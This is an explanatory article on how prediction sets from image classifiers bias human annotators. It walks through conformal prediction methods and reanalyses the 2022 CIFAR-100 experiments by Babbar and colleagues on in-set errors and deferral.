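# How Showing a Model's Candidate Labels Biases Human Annotators

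## What a prediction set is and how annotators use it

Annotators assign labels to items, such as an animal to a photograph or a diagnosis to a scan. A classifier, which is a model trained to do the same job, can help by showing them a prediction set, a short list of labels that probably includes the right one. Narrowing a hundred labels to a handful often helps annotators. But the set also shows them wrong labels that the model appears to recommend, and annotators who make mistakes tend to pick one of those.

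Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, reproduce a screen from an experiment with online participants, whom they call experts. The screen showed a picture of a forest from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 categories, with text that began "The classifier is 90% sure that the true answer is in" and then listed willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. The participant then had to say what the image showed.

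The correct label, "forest", was not on the list. A participant could still have answered "forest", but someone who sees trees and reads that the answer is almost certainly one of five labels will find only one label with a tree in it, "willow tree", which is close enough to seem right. The researchers picked this image because its list lacked the right label, but nothing on the screen distinguished it from the many lists that include the right one. A set without the true label is called a missed set, and a wrong answer that comes from the set, such as "willow tree" here, is an in-set error. The way the set was built explains what the "90%" meant and why it didn't help with this picture.

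### From a classifier's outputs to a set

An image classifier produces one number per label. Its last step, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing in this step makes the values match how often the labels are correct. Labels with an estimated probability of 0.9 may be correct far less than 90% of the time.

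Conformal prediction is a way of building sets that does not take these numbers at face value. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their group developed it in the 1990s, and *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for quantifying uncertainty. It leaves the classifier alone. It uses a batch of held-out items, with known labels, that the model never saw in training, and checks how low the estimated probability of a true label tends to fall. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe for the most common version:

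1. Score each held-out item as 1 minus the estimated probability of its true label. A high score marks an item on which the model did badly.
2. Choose a tolerated error rate α, sort the n scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This quantile is the cut-off.
3. For a new item, include every label whose own score (1 minus its estimated probability) is no higher than the cut-off.

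Suppose there are nine held-out photographs and the target is 80%, so α is 0.2. The classifier gave the nine true labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, so the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.70, and a label is included in the set if its estimated probability is at least 0.30. For a 90% target, the position is 9, the cut-off rises to 0.90, and a probability of 0.10 is enough. The table shows both rules applied to three new photographs of forests in an invented task with four labels.

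| Photograph | Forest | Willow tree | Snake | Lizard | Set at 80% | Set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | forest | forest |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.18 | willow tree, forest | willow tree, forest, lizard |
| C | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.08 | willow tree, snake | willow tree, snake, forest |

For photograph B, the model's best guess is wrong, but the prediction set includes the correct label. Photograph C at 80% is a smaller version of the CIFAR-100 forest case.

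The recipe works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. Eight times in ten, it lands in one of the lowest eight places, and the true label is then in the set. The argument requires only that the items be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their statistics. Exchangeability could fail if, for example, the held-out scans come from one hospital and the new scans from another.

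The guarantee holds regardless of the classifier's quality, but a poor classifier can make the sets useless. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the correct one at the promised rate.

### What coverage promises

Coverage is the share of items whose prediction set contains the true label. The guarantee holds only "on average, not for a particular image", as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) write in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) note in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that no method can guarantee coverage for each image separately without strong assumptions about the data. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, cite a proof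 that, for continuous inputs, a method with such a guarantee would have to list every label every time.

People, including specialists, easily get this wrong. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) introduce the method with a patient whose prediction set is {B, D} at the 95% level, and explain that his disease is B or D with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading and compare it to the familiar mistake of thinking that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The sentence on the forest screen encourages the same mistake by attaching 90% to five particular labels, when the figure describes how often sets contain the correct label over the long run. For that picture, the chance was zero because the set did not contain the correct label.

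Misses can also be unevenly distributed, even when average coverage is on target. Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped images from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, by the size of their prediction sets, with overall coverage fixed at 90%. With a strong penalty on large sets, coverage was 92% for sets of at most one label and 71% for sets of seven to ten. With a penalty a tenth as strong, coverage was between 86% and 92% in every size group. So two systems can both have 90% coverage overall, while one has its misses concentrated on the hard images, where annotators have most reason to look at the suggestions.

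Higher coverage means larger sets. In the table, moving from 80% to 90% brings forest back for photograph C and adds lizard to photograph B, where it doesn't help. The sets are nested, so raising the target never removes a label. At 100%, as Bellotti and Zhao remark, the set lists every label, which makes it useless. With very few held-out items, this happens at lower targets too. For example, a 95% target with nine photographs requires a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to include every label. Angelopoulos and Bates use about 500 held-out items in their example.

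At a fixed target, harder images also get larger sets. The model gives one label most of the probability for photograph A, so that set has only one label. It spreads the probability across more labels for B and C, so their sets are larger. Set size is therefore a rough signal of how unsure the model is, and five labels for a forest should count as a warning that it is unsure.

### Score variants and top-k lists

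Researchers have changed the score in step 1 to get sets with better properties, and three variants recur in the experiments with annotators.

The worked example uses LAC, the least ambiguous classifier. Sadinle and colleagues showed that its single probability threshold gives the smallest average set for a given coverage when the probabilities are accurate, though some sets can be empty. APS (adaptive prediction sets), by Romano and colleagues, adds labels from the most likely downwards until their total probability reaches a calibrated cut-off. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.9, the set contains the first two labels. RAPS, the regularised version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking, which removes long tails of improbable labels.

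The choice of method greatly affects how many labels an annotator sees. On ImageNet, with one of the stronger classifiers in the comparison and coverage at 90%, APS sets averaged 19.7 labels and RAPS sets averaged 2.00. Babbar and colleagues found that APS produced more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images in CIFAR-100. They used RAPS for their experiments with people, and the forest set is a RAPS set.

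A top-k list is a simpler alternative that shows the model's k most probable labels, with the same k for every item. It can also reach a coverage target if k is chosen on held-out data. In the same ImageNet comparison, reaching the target took an average of 2.42 labels, using a mixture of lists of two and lists of three, which is less than half a label longer than the RAPS average. The larger difference is that the length of a top-k list doesn't indicate which items are difficult. A top-5 list has five labels whether the picture is blurred or clear, and on the clear picture at least four of them are wrong labels that a conformal set could have left out.

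### What people do with a set

All of these guarantees apply to the set, not to the answer an annotator gives after reading it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a gap remains between progress in conformal methods and their practical impact. Part of the difficulty is that a plain set does not indicate which of its labels is more credible, so the annotator needs a strategy for choosing among them.

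Hullman and colleagues distinguish two broad strategies for using a prediction set, based on what participants reported in an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues (2024). Some participants formed their own judgement first and then used the set to check it. Others considered only the labels in the set. The second strategy is certain to fail on the forest picture because the set doesn't include "forest". Annotators who use the first strategy and judge the picture to be a forest can at least notice that the label is missing.

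How the annotator resolves that conflict depends on how much weight they give the "90%". Hullman and colleagues formalise one possibility, in which the annotator spreads 90% of their belief over the labels in the set and 10% over the rest, keeping the proportions of their earlier beliefs within each group. Suppose an annotator initially gave forest 90%, willow tree 5%, the other four candidates 1% together, and everything else 4%. After seeing the set, they would give willow tree 0.9 × 5/6, or 75%, and forest 0.1 × 90/94, or just under 10%. Relying on a 90% figure that never applied to this image has moved them from near certainty in the correct label to fair confidence in a wrong one.

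Simulations use simplified annotators. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses an "expert verifier", who finds the true label whenever the set contains it, and a "random guesser", who picks a label from the set at random. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% on photograph B leaves the verifier's answer correct but lowers the guesser's chance of being right from one in two to one in three. On photograph C, the same change helps both, because the 80% set didn't contain the true label. Real annotators presumably fall somewhere between the two, so no single coverage level will suit them all.

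Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to shift towards a value or label seen beforehand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. Subjects who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Unlike the wheel's irrelevant number, a classifier's suggestions are usually informative, so a shift towards them is not in itself a sign of anchoring.

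Over-reliance means following the model's output when it is wrong, whatever the annotator's reasoning. An annotator whom a correct suggestion pulls towards the right answer shows anchoring without over-reliance. An annotator who barely looks at the forest and chooses "willow tree" from a set that omits forest, reasonably trusting that the classifier is mostly right, over-relies but is not necessarily anchored. Answering "willow tree" for photograph B, whose set did include forest, is an in-set error but not over-reliance, because the set was right. Counts of in-set errors mix these different errors unless researchers separate them.

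How much harm a prediction set can do when it omits the correct label depends on the interface. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, distinguish a strict display, which accepts only labels from the set, from a lenient one, which accepts any label. When the set omits the correct label, a strict display guarantees a wrong answer, while a lenient one still allows a correct answer if the annotator judges that they should choose a label outside the set. They class the 2022 experiment as lenient.

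With deferral, the annotator labels an item without seeing any prediction from the model. Babbar and colleagues tested this by showing a second group of participants the same forest picture without the five labels. A message said that the classifier was unsure and was leaving the answer to them to avoid misleading them.

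## The 2022 experiment that measured the bias

The forest picture comes from two small studies that Babbar and colleagues ran on CIFAR-100 images in 2022. The first study compared prediction sets with a single suggested label. In the second, the researchers compared showing a set for every image with a system that withholds the set for some images, and they counted how often participants gave a wrong answer that was in the set.

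The researchers paid participants £10 an hour through Prolific, a website for recruiting people to take part in research, and rejected anyone who misclassified three easy images at the start. The classifier was a WideResNet, a common type of image network, and it was right about 65% of the time. People were about as accurate in a separate control study, where 20 participants classified 15 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images and got 69% right. Those 20 saw different images from the participants in the two main studies, so their score is only a rough guide to human ability and not an unaided control, which would need people to label the same images without any model output.

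### A set against a single label

In the single-label study, 30 people in two equal groups classified the same 18 images. One group saw the model's most probable label (the top-1 label), and the other saw a RAPS set with a coverage target of 90%. The researchers sorted the test images into three bands of difficulty by the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels. They took six images from each band, including two for which the top-1 label was wrong but the set contained the right one.

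Participants named the class, then rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were and how useful they found the model's suggestion. At the end they rated their trust in the model on the same scale.

| Measure | Top-1 label | RAPS set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| Accuracy, easiest third | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.486 |
| Accuracy, hardest third | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.828 |
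| Usefulness, all images | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
| Usefulness, hardest third | 5.30 | 7.28 | 0.001 |
| Confidence, all images | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.082 |
| Trust in the model | 5.87 | 8.00 | below 0.001 |

People liked the sets better than the top-1 label and trusted the model more when they saw sets, but they were no more accurate. Babbar and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that sets "improve human-AI team performance." That is true only if performance includes trust and perceived usefulness, because they report in the body of the paper that accuracy did not differ significantly.

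It is surprising that both groups were 76% accurate, given the suggestions they saw. The researchers explain that the six images with wrong top-1 labels match the model's 65% accuracy, which implies that the other twelve top-1 labels were right. If so, every set in this study contained the true label, while a third of the single labels were wrong. The group with single labels was therefore more accurate than its suggestions, which were right only 67% of the time, so its members must have overruled some of the wrong ones.

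This study therefore also contained no sets that left out the correct answer, so it could show that people trust sets, but not what happens when a set they trust omits the answer.

*Set Valued Predictions for Human-AI Teams*, Babbar's 2022 master's thesis, adds a group that is missing from the paper. To test whether people simply like lists, it showed fifteen new participants the same images with the top-1 label and three labels drawn at random, which made the lists about as long as an average RAPS set. People didn't simply like lists, as they rated trust at 5.73 and usefulness at 5.01, both close to the scores for a single label. Their accuracy was 0.72, not significantly lower than with RAPS.

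On the easiest images, this group scored 0.81, against 0.90 for the people who saw only the top-1 label. The two displays differed only in the three random labels. Babbar does not test this gap, and with 15 people in each group the margins of error overlap, but its direction is what one would expect if seeing wrong labels leads people to give wrong answers.

### A set against a smaller set or none

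In the deferral study, the researchers compared ordinary RAPS with a version called D-RAPS, which defers on some images and builds sets only for the rest. D-RAPS tends to defer on images where the classifier is unsure, so the remaining sets are smaller. The average RAPS set shrank from 3.75 labels to 2.36 when the system deferred on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 test images.

Sixty people in two groups classified 15 images that had not appeared in the single-label study. One group saw the RAPS set with every image. For 12 of the images, both systems produced a set containing the true label, and the D-RAPS set was smaller. For the other three, including the forest, the RAPS set did not contain the true label and D-RAPS deferred, so the D-RAPS group saw no set.

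The D-RAPS group got 76% of the images right and the RAPS group 67% (p = 0.002). On the 12 images for which both groups saw a set, the D-RAPS group got 88% right and the RAPS group 81% (p = 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). The D-RAPS group also reported higher trust (8.00 against 6.87) and found the suggestions more useful (7.93 against 6.32).

The gain was concentrated on difficult images. Babbar divides the 15 images into three groups by the model's entropy. In the hardest group, participants' accuracy was 0.67 with D-RAPS and 0.55 with RAPS. In the easiest group, it was slightly lower with D-RAPS, at 0.83 against 0.87, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

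### The in-set error rate

To find out whether the sets themselves led people astray, Babbar and colleagues define a quantity they call the bias towards incorrect predictions, which is the in-set error rate:

Bias = E[ 1(h(x) ∈ Γ(x)) × 1(h(x) ≠ y) ]

Here x is an image, y its true label, h(x) the participant's answer and Γ(x) the set on the screen. Each 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so their product is 1 only when the answer is in the set and wrong. E is the average over participants and images. On slides about the thesis, Babbar writes the same quantity as the number of wrong answers found in the set divided by the total number of examples.

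On the forest picture, "willow tree" counts as 1 because it is wrong and was among the five labels. The correct answer, "forest", counts as 0, and so does "pine tree", which is wrong but was not among the labels. The measure is the share of all answers, including correct ones, that are wrong and match one of the five labels.

Babbar and colleagues report three values:

- 0.063 for the D-RAPS group on the 12 images with sets
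- 0.189 for the RAPS group on the same 12 images
- 0.933 for the RAPS group on the three images with missed sets

They conclude that wrong labels in a set influence people, more so when the set is large, and they warn against deploying models with large sets in critical settings. Babbar links this to experiments by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues with yes-or-no classifiers, in which people made more errors when shown a wrong prediction than when shown none. The version of the paper in the proceedings of IJCAI, an AI conference, states the result in one sentence and gives the formula and values in the supplement.

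The three numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because each depends on how many errors people made and on what was in the set. The accuracies from the same study provide some of that information. The calculations below are not in the paper. They use its averages, which are rounded to two decimals, so the results are approximate, especially for the three missed sets.

### Where the errors fell

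On the 12 images, the RAPS group was wrong 19% of the time. In-set errors made up 18.9% of all its answers, or nearly all of its errors. The D-RAPS group was wrong 12% of the time, and in-set errors made up 6.3% of all its answers, or about half of its errors.

Subtracting each group's correct answers on the other 12 images from its total gives its accuracy on the three images with missed sets. The RAPS group scored 67% over all 15 images, or 10.05 correct answers per person, and 81% over the other 12, or 9.72. That leaves 0.33 correct answers for the three images, or 11%. The same subtraction for the D-RAPS group gives 11.40 − 10.56 = 0.84, or 28%. Rounding could move either result by four or five percentage points.

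The table converts all of this into answers per hundred.

| Images | Group | Right | Wrong, in the set | Wrong, not in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with the true label in the set | RAPS | 81 | 19 | about 0 |
| 12 with the true label in the set | D-RAPS | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 with missed RAPS sets | RAPS | 7 to 11 | 93 | about 0 |
| 3 with missed RAPS sets | D-RAPS (no set) | 28 | no set | 72 |

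The RAPS entry for the missed sets is a range because the published figures are barely consistent. If 93.3% of the answers were in-set errors, at most 6.7% could have been right, but the subtraction gives 11%. Rounding can only just account for a figure as low as 6.7%.

In the rows for the 12 images, in-set errors were about 13 points lower in the D-RAPS group (0.063 versus 0.189), but accuracy was only seven points higher. The other six points were wrong answers outside the set. The drop in in-set errors therefore overstates how many answers the smaller sets corrected. One plausible reason is that some people would have misread the image the same way whatever labels they saw, and a smaller set was less likely to include their mistake.

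### Did people rely more on the sets that were wrong?

If anything, participants chose labels outside the RAPS set slightly more often on the three images where the set contained only wrong labels. Babbar takes the 0.933 as evidence that they relied on the sets much more for those images, but 0.933 is lower than the share of answers that came from the set on the other 12 images. Those sets contained the true label, so every correct answer was also an answer from the set. The 81% of answers that were correct and the 18.9% that were in-set errors add up to over 99%.

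The two kinds of image differed in whether the list included the true label. Annotators who habitually choose from the list will be mostly right when it includes the true label and always wrong when it doesn't. This habit produces the jump from 0.189 to 0.933 without any increase in reliance on the list.

People in the RAPS group almost always chose a label from the set they were shown, even though they were allowed to answer outside it and people in the D-RAPS group did so. The RAPS group had some reason to stay within the sets, which were designed to contain the correct label 90% of the time.

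### How much harm the missed sets did

The D-RAPS group's answers on the three deferred images are the closest thing in the study to an unaided control. Participants saw no labels for these images and got about 28% right, far below the 69% people scored on randomly chosen images, so the images were hard for people as well as for the classifier. Since about 72 in every hundred answered wrongly without a set, most of the 93 in-set errors per hundred in the RAPS group would probably have been errors of some kind anyway.

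The harm to accuracy is the gap between 28% and the RAPS group's 7 to 11%, or about 17 to 21 points. This is a large effect, since the sets led the group to miss well over half of the correct answers it might otherwise have given. But it is much smaller than 0.933, which a reader might mistake for the share of answers that the sets spoiled. The sets may also have changed which wrong labels people chose, but the researchers do not report what the D-RAPS group answered on these images.

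Across all 15 images, the D-RAPS group led by nine percentage points. Deferring on the three images accounts for three to four of those points, and showing smaller sets on the other 12 accounts for five to six. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from showing fewer labels, although the difference on those 12 images narrowly missed statistical significance.

The same subtraction works for the confidence ratings, and the result is more worrying than the accuracies. Over all 15 images, the two groups reported nearly identical average confidence, 7.28 with RAPS and 7.31 with D-RAPS. On the 12 images where both groups saw sets, the averages were 7.31 and 7.78. The other three images must then have averaged about 7.2 in the RAPS group and 5.4 in the D-RAPS group. People who saw a set that missed the correct label were nearly always wrong, but they were about as confident as on the images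 where four answers in five were right. People who saw no set were much less confident, perhaps partly because they read a message that the classifier was also uncertain.

Participants did not seem to notice that sets missing the correct label were unhelpful. The RAPS group's average usefulness rating was 6.32 over all images and 6.19 over the 12 whose sets contained the correct label, which implies about 6.8 for the three sets that could only mislead them. In the single-label study, people also rated RAPS sets more useful on hard images than on easy ones (7.28 against 6.35), so these ratings probably reflect how much help people wanted rather than how much they got.

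### What the design leaves open

All the figures on missed sets come from three images. About 28% of unaided answers were correct, but the averages don't show whether each image was hard for most people or whether one was fairly easy and two were nearly impossible. The significance tests treat each participant's average as one observation, so they indicate whether the result would hold for other people looking at the same images, but not whether it would hold for other images.

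The researchers also selected the images by hand. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), which describes a later and larger experiment, criticises the 2022 studies for using images chosen to highlight wrong top-1 labels or smaller sets after deferral. This selection favours D-RAPS in several ways. All 12 of its sets contained the true label, although a 90% target would normally let some miss. Its sets were smaller than the RAPS sets on every image, because the researchers made that a condition for including them. It deferred only on images where the RAPS set was wrong, whereas in normal use it would also withhold some sets that contain the true label. The nine-point lead is therefore not an estimate of what deferral would gain on a representative sample of images.

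For the RAPS group, the selection had the opposite effect. Three of its 15 sets (20%) left out the correct label, although the text beside each set said the classifier was "90% sure". Participants who believed this were relying on a system that was wrong twice as often as stated. People who saw an accurate figure, or who learned over many images how often the sets left out the correct label, might have been more willing to choose a label outside the set.

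The wording of the task may have pushed participants in the same direction. The prompt asked for their answer "given these predictions", which someone could easily read as an instruction to choose among them. If a participant answered "willow tree" because they thought the task was to pick the best label on the list, the answer would still count as an in-set error, but it would not be good evidence that the list changed what they saw in the picture.

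Babbar and colleagues also do not report whether participants saw the full list of 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and neither their poster nor the description of the studies in Babbar's thesis makes this clear. If the screen showed only the labels in the set, anyone who wanted to give a different label had to guess which words counted as valid answers, so staying within the set was the safe choice.

This would affect the comparison group as well, because participants without a list would have seen no valid labels on a deferred image. Some may have described the picture sensibly in words that didn't match any class, and the researchers would have had to decide whether to mark those answers wrong. The 28% could then understate how well people recognised the images, and the harm from sets that missed the correct label could be larger than 17 to 21 points. If everyone did have the full list, the fact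 that participants almost always chose labels from the sets is stronger evidence that the sets influenced them.

The participants were members of the public who had passed a check on three easy pictures. Their answers are evidence of how crowdworkers sort everyday images, a common way of producing training data. The results may not apply to a radiologist, who has more knowledge to contradict a list and more to lose by following it. Babbar asks whether the conclusions carry over to real-world data, and says future designs should test for and control over-reliance.

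He also notes that the samples were small. For the deferral study, he calculates that 22 people per group, fewer than the 30 he had, would have been enough to detect the overall difference in accuracy. But he made this calculation after the experiment and assumed the observed difference was the true one, so 30 may not be enough if the true difference is smaller.

The number of participants is not entirely certain. Babbar and colleagues give 120 in the abstract, but the groups described in the text add up to 90, and one figure caption has 15 people per group. Adding the 20 people in the control study and the 15 in the thesis's extra group brings the total to 125, which still doesn't match the abstract. Babbar's thesis agrees with the text, with 15 people per group in the single-label study and 30 per group in the deferral study. With those group sizes, the 0.933 is 84 of 90 answers, given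 by 30 people about the same three pictures. The number of images in the single-label study also varies, from 18 in the text to 15 on the poster.

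## Separating the display's effect from ordinary error

A study can report a high in-set error rate even if its prediction sets never changed an annotator's answer, because some wrong answers would have matched a label in the set anyway.

### Why the rate can change when behaviour doesn't

The in-set error rate is the product of two shares:

In-set error rate = (share of answers that are wrong) × (share of wrong answers that are in the set)

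The in-set error rate is the share of all answers that are both wrong and in the displayed set, so it cannot exceed the total error rate. Suppose a careful group gets 10% of its answers wrong, and every wrong answer is in the set. Its in-set error rate is 0.10. A weaker group gets 40% wrong, with half of the wrong answers in the set, so its rate is 0.20. The weaker group appears twice as biased, although a smaller share of its errors is in the set.

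The second share depends on what the set contains. If the set contains only the true label, no wrong answer can match it, so the rate is zero. In the 2022 deferral study, Babbar and colleagues showed two groups the same picture of a cockroach. One group saw a RAPS set of cockroach, spider, rocket, lizard and otter, and the other saw a D-RAPS set of cockroach alone. Anyone who mistook the cockroach for a spider raised the in-set error rate in the first group but not in the second.

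Ordinary errors are also more likely to fall inside a larger set by chance. If an annotator ignores the display, mislabels 20% of images in a ten-category task, and spreads those errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, the in-set error rate is about 0.02 when each set contains one wrong label and 0.09 when it contains four. The rate reaches 0.20 when the set lists all ten categories, even though such a list gives no information. Because the rate would tend to rise with the number of wrong labels even if nobody read them, the higher rate with RAPS sets in 2022 is not in itself evidence that the extra labels misled people.

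Under a strict display, every answer comes from the set, so the in-set error rate equals the total error rate. A strict display could therefore have a higher in-set error rate than a lenient one even if people made fewer errors overall with it.

### People and models make some of the same mistakes

Annotators make some errors more often than others. A blurred cockroach looks more like a spider than a bridge, so someone who mislabels it is more likely to choose "spider", and a classifier is likely to give "spider" more probability than "bridge". Many errors would therefore match a label in the set even if annotators never saw it.

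People and models also tend to fail on the same images. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of image network to diagnose skin lesions and found 823 images that all of them got wrong. If errors had nothing to do with the image, the expected number would have been three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 images that all the networks had got wrong and 80 that all had got right. Without help from a model, the dermatologists were right on 29.6% of the first group and 66.2% of the second.

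An earlier study found that doctors do worse on images that an AI misclassifies. Cino and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the images could explain this, even if the AI had no influence. The same caution applies to missed sets, because the model did badly on those images too. The gap may be smaller there, since Cino and colleagues compared two extremes.

Researchers measure this overlap with error consistency, which reflects how often two observers are both right or both wrong about an image, beyond chance. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for image models, reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalyzes earlier experiments and confirms that people's errors match other people's errors more closely than they match models' errors.

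Error consistency ignores whether two observers gave the same wrong label, which is what matters for in-set errors. *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Hagos and Lundström, 2025) comes closer to measuring this by comparing prediction sets with the labels that several people gave to the same image. On CIFAR-10H, a collection of everyday images with about 50 human labels each, RAPS sets contained on average about 70% of the different labels people had given. That figure counts the true label, which was nearly always in the set, so the sets presumably contained a smaller share of people's wrong labels. Set size was also a poor guide to how many different labels people gave, with correlations ranging from −0.03 to 0.41 across four image collections.

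The overlap is partial and varies between tasks, so researchers can't correct for it with a standard figure. They need to measure it with a control in which annotators don't see the model's candidate labels.

### One hundred images with and without the set

Suppose annotators label 100 images on their own, then label the same images again, with no memory of their earlier answers, on a lenient display that shows the model's set of candidate labels beside each image. We can still check whether each unaided answer is in the set the model would have shown.

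| Answer without the set | Right with the set | Wrong, in the set | Wrong, not in the set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 66 | 4 | 0 | 70 |
| Wrong, in the set | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong, not in the set | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 75 | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The increase in in-set errors from 12 to 20 overstates the display's harm, because only four of the 20 replaced a right answer. Of the other 16, nine were already in-set errors without the display, and seven replaced a different wrong answer. The display also corrected nine wrong answers, so accuracy rose from 70% to 75%.

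The seven answers that moved from one wrong label to another don't affect accuracy, but they may still do harm if several annotators vote on each image. Scattered wrong answers usually lose the vote, but a wrong label can win if the annotators all choose it from the same set of candidates.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 sets are missed sets and that all four spoiled answers were on those ten images.

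| Images | Display | Right | Wrong, in the set | Wrong, not in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with missed sets | None | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 with missed sets | Set | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 90 with the true label in the set | None | 65 | 10 | 15 |
| 90 with the true label in the set | Set | 74 | 12 | 4 |

### What a study should report

Four further measures show different parts of what happened in this example.

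| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-set error rate | In-set errors ÷ all answers | 20/100 = 20% | Answers given with the set |
| Share of errors inside the set | In-set errors ÷ all errors | 20/25 = 80% | Answers given with the set |
| Excess in-set error | In-set error rate with the set − rate without it | 20% − 12% = 8 points | An unaided control |
| In-set error rate on missed sets | In-set errors ÷ answers, for missed sets only | 8/10 = 80% | Enough missed sets |
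| Switch rate | Answers that move into the set ÷ first answers outside it | 17/23 = 74% | An answer recorded before the set appears |

The share of errors inside the set doesn't depend directly on how many errors people make. But 40% of the unaided errors (12 of 30) were already inside the sets, so 80% overstates the display's influence. The share can even rise when the display only corrects errors. If the display had corrected all 18 errors outside the sets and changed nothing else, the remaining 12 would all be inside, and the share would be 100% even though the display had caused no errors.

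Excess in-set error excludes wrong answers that would have fallen in the displayed set anyway. To calculate it, researchers have to score the control group's unaided answers against the sets that the other group saw. Comparing RAPS with D-RAPS requires a separate baseline for each, because the same unaided answers will match the larger sets more often.

The excess is also a net figure. The eight points in the example are 11 new in-set errors minus three that the display corrected, and seven of those 11 answers were already wrong without the display. A display that caused as many in-set errors as it corrected would have an excess of zero.

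On missed sets, every answer from the set is wrong, so the in-set error rate measures only how often people answer from the set. In the example this rate is 80%, but the sets lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, from five right answers in ten without them to one in ten with them. A study should therefore report unaided accuracy on the same images beside the in-set error rate. It also needs many images, because at 90% coverage a random sample of 15 would contain an average of only 1.5 missed sets.

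Measuring the switch rate requires that annotators answer before they see the model's output and can revise afterward. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used this design with a single suggested answer. They calculated how often participants switched to the suggestion when their first answer differed from it. They called this rate over-reliance when the suggestion was wrong.

For a prediction set, the natural equivalent is the fraction of first answers outside the set that move into it. If the unaided answers in the example are also the first answers, 23 of them are outside the set: 18 wrong answers and the five right answers on images where the set misses the true label. When the set misses the true label, six of eight outside answers move into it. When the set contains the true label, 11 of 15 do. These rates, 75% and 73%, are almost the same, so the annotators follow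 the sets about as readily when the sets are wrong as when they are right, even though the in-set error rates for the two groups of images are very different (80% and 13%).

The switch rate doesn't count changes from one label in the set to another. It would leave out the three answers in the example that changed from a wrong label in the set to the right one. It would also leave out a change from "forest" to "willow tree" by someone who labeled photograph B and then saw both labels listed.

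Some annotators will revise their answer on a second look whatever is on the screen, so the study needs a control group that looks twice without seeing any model output. Annotators who have already committed to an answer may also be less willing to change it, in which case the switch rate would understate how much they follow candidate labels shown from the start.

The rate also varies with how much people trust the AI, so it is not a fixed property of the display. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less.

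### What a comparison between groups leaves open

Most studies compare a group that sees the set with an unaided group. This gives the totals in the transition table but not the cells. In the example, the comparison would show that right answers rose from 70 to 75, but the set could have spoiled no right answers and corrected five wrong ones, or spoiled 25 and corrected all 30. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the totals don't exclude it.

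Medical statisticians have the same problem. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) defines the treatment harm rate as the share of people who would have a good outcome without a treatment and a bad one with it. Random assignment does not reveal this share, because nobody is observed both with and without the treatment. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) makes the same point about the probability of benefit, which a randomised trial cannot determine without strong, untestable assumptions.

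Dividing the images into groups narrows the range for the number of answers the sets spoiled. On the ten images with missed sets, right answers fell from five to one, so the sets must have spoiled four or five answers. On the other 90 images, right answers rose from 65 to 74, so the sets could have spoiled anywhere from zero to 16. The total is therefore between four and 21, compared with zero to 25 before the division. Sampling error aside, this shows that the sets did some harm, which the overall gain in accuracy had hidden.

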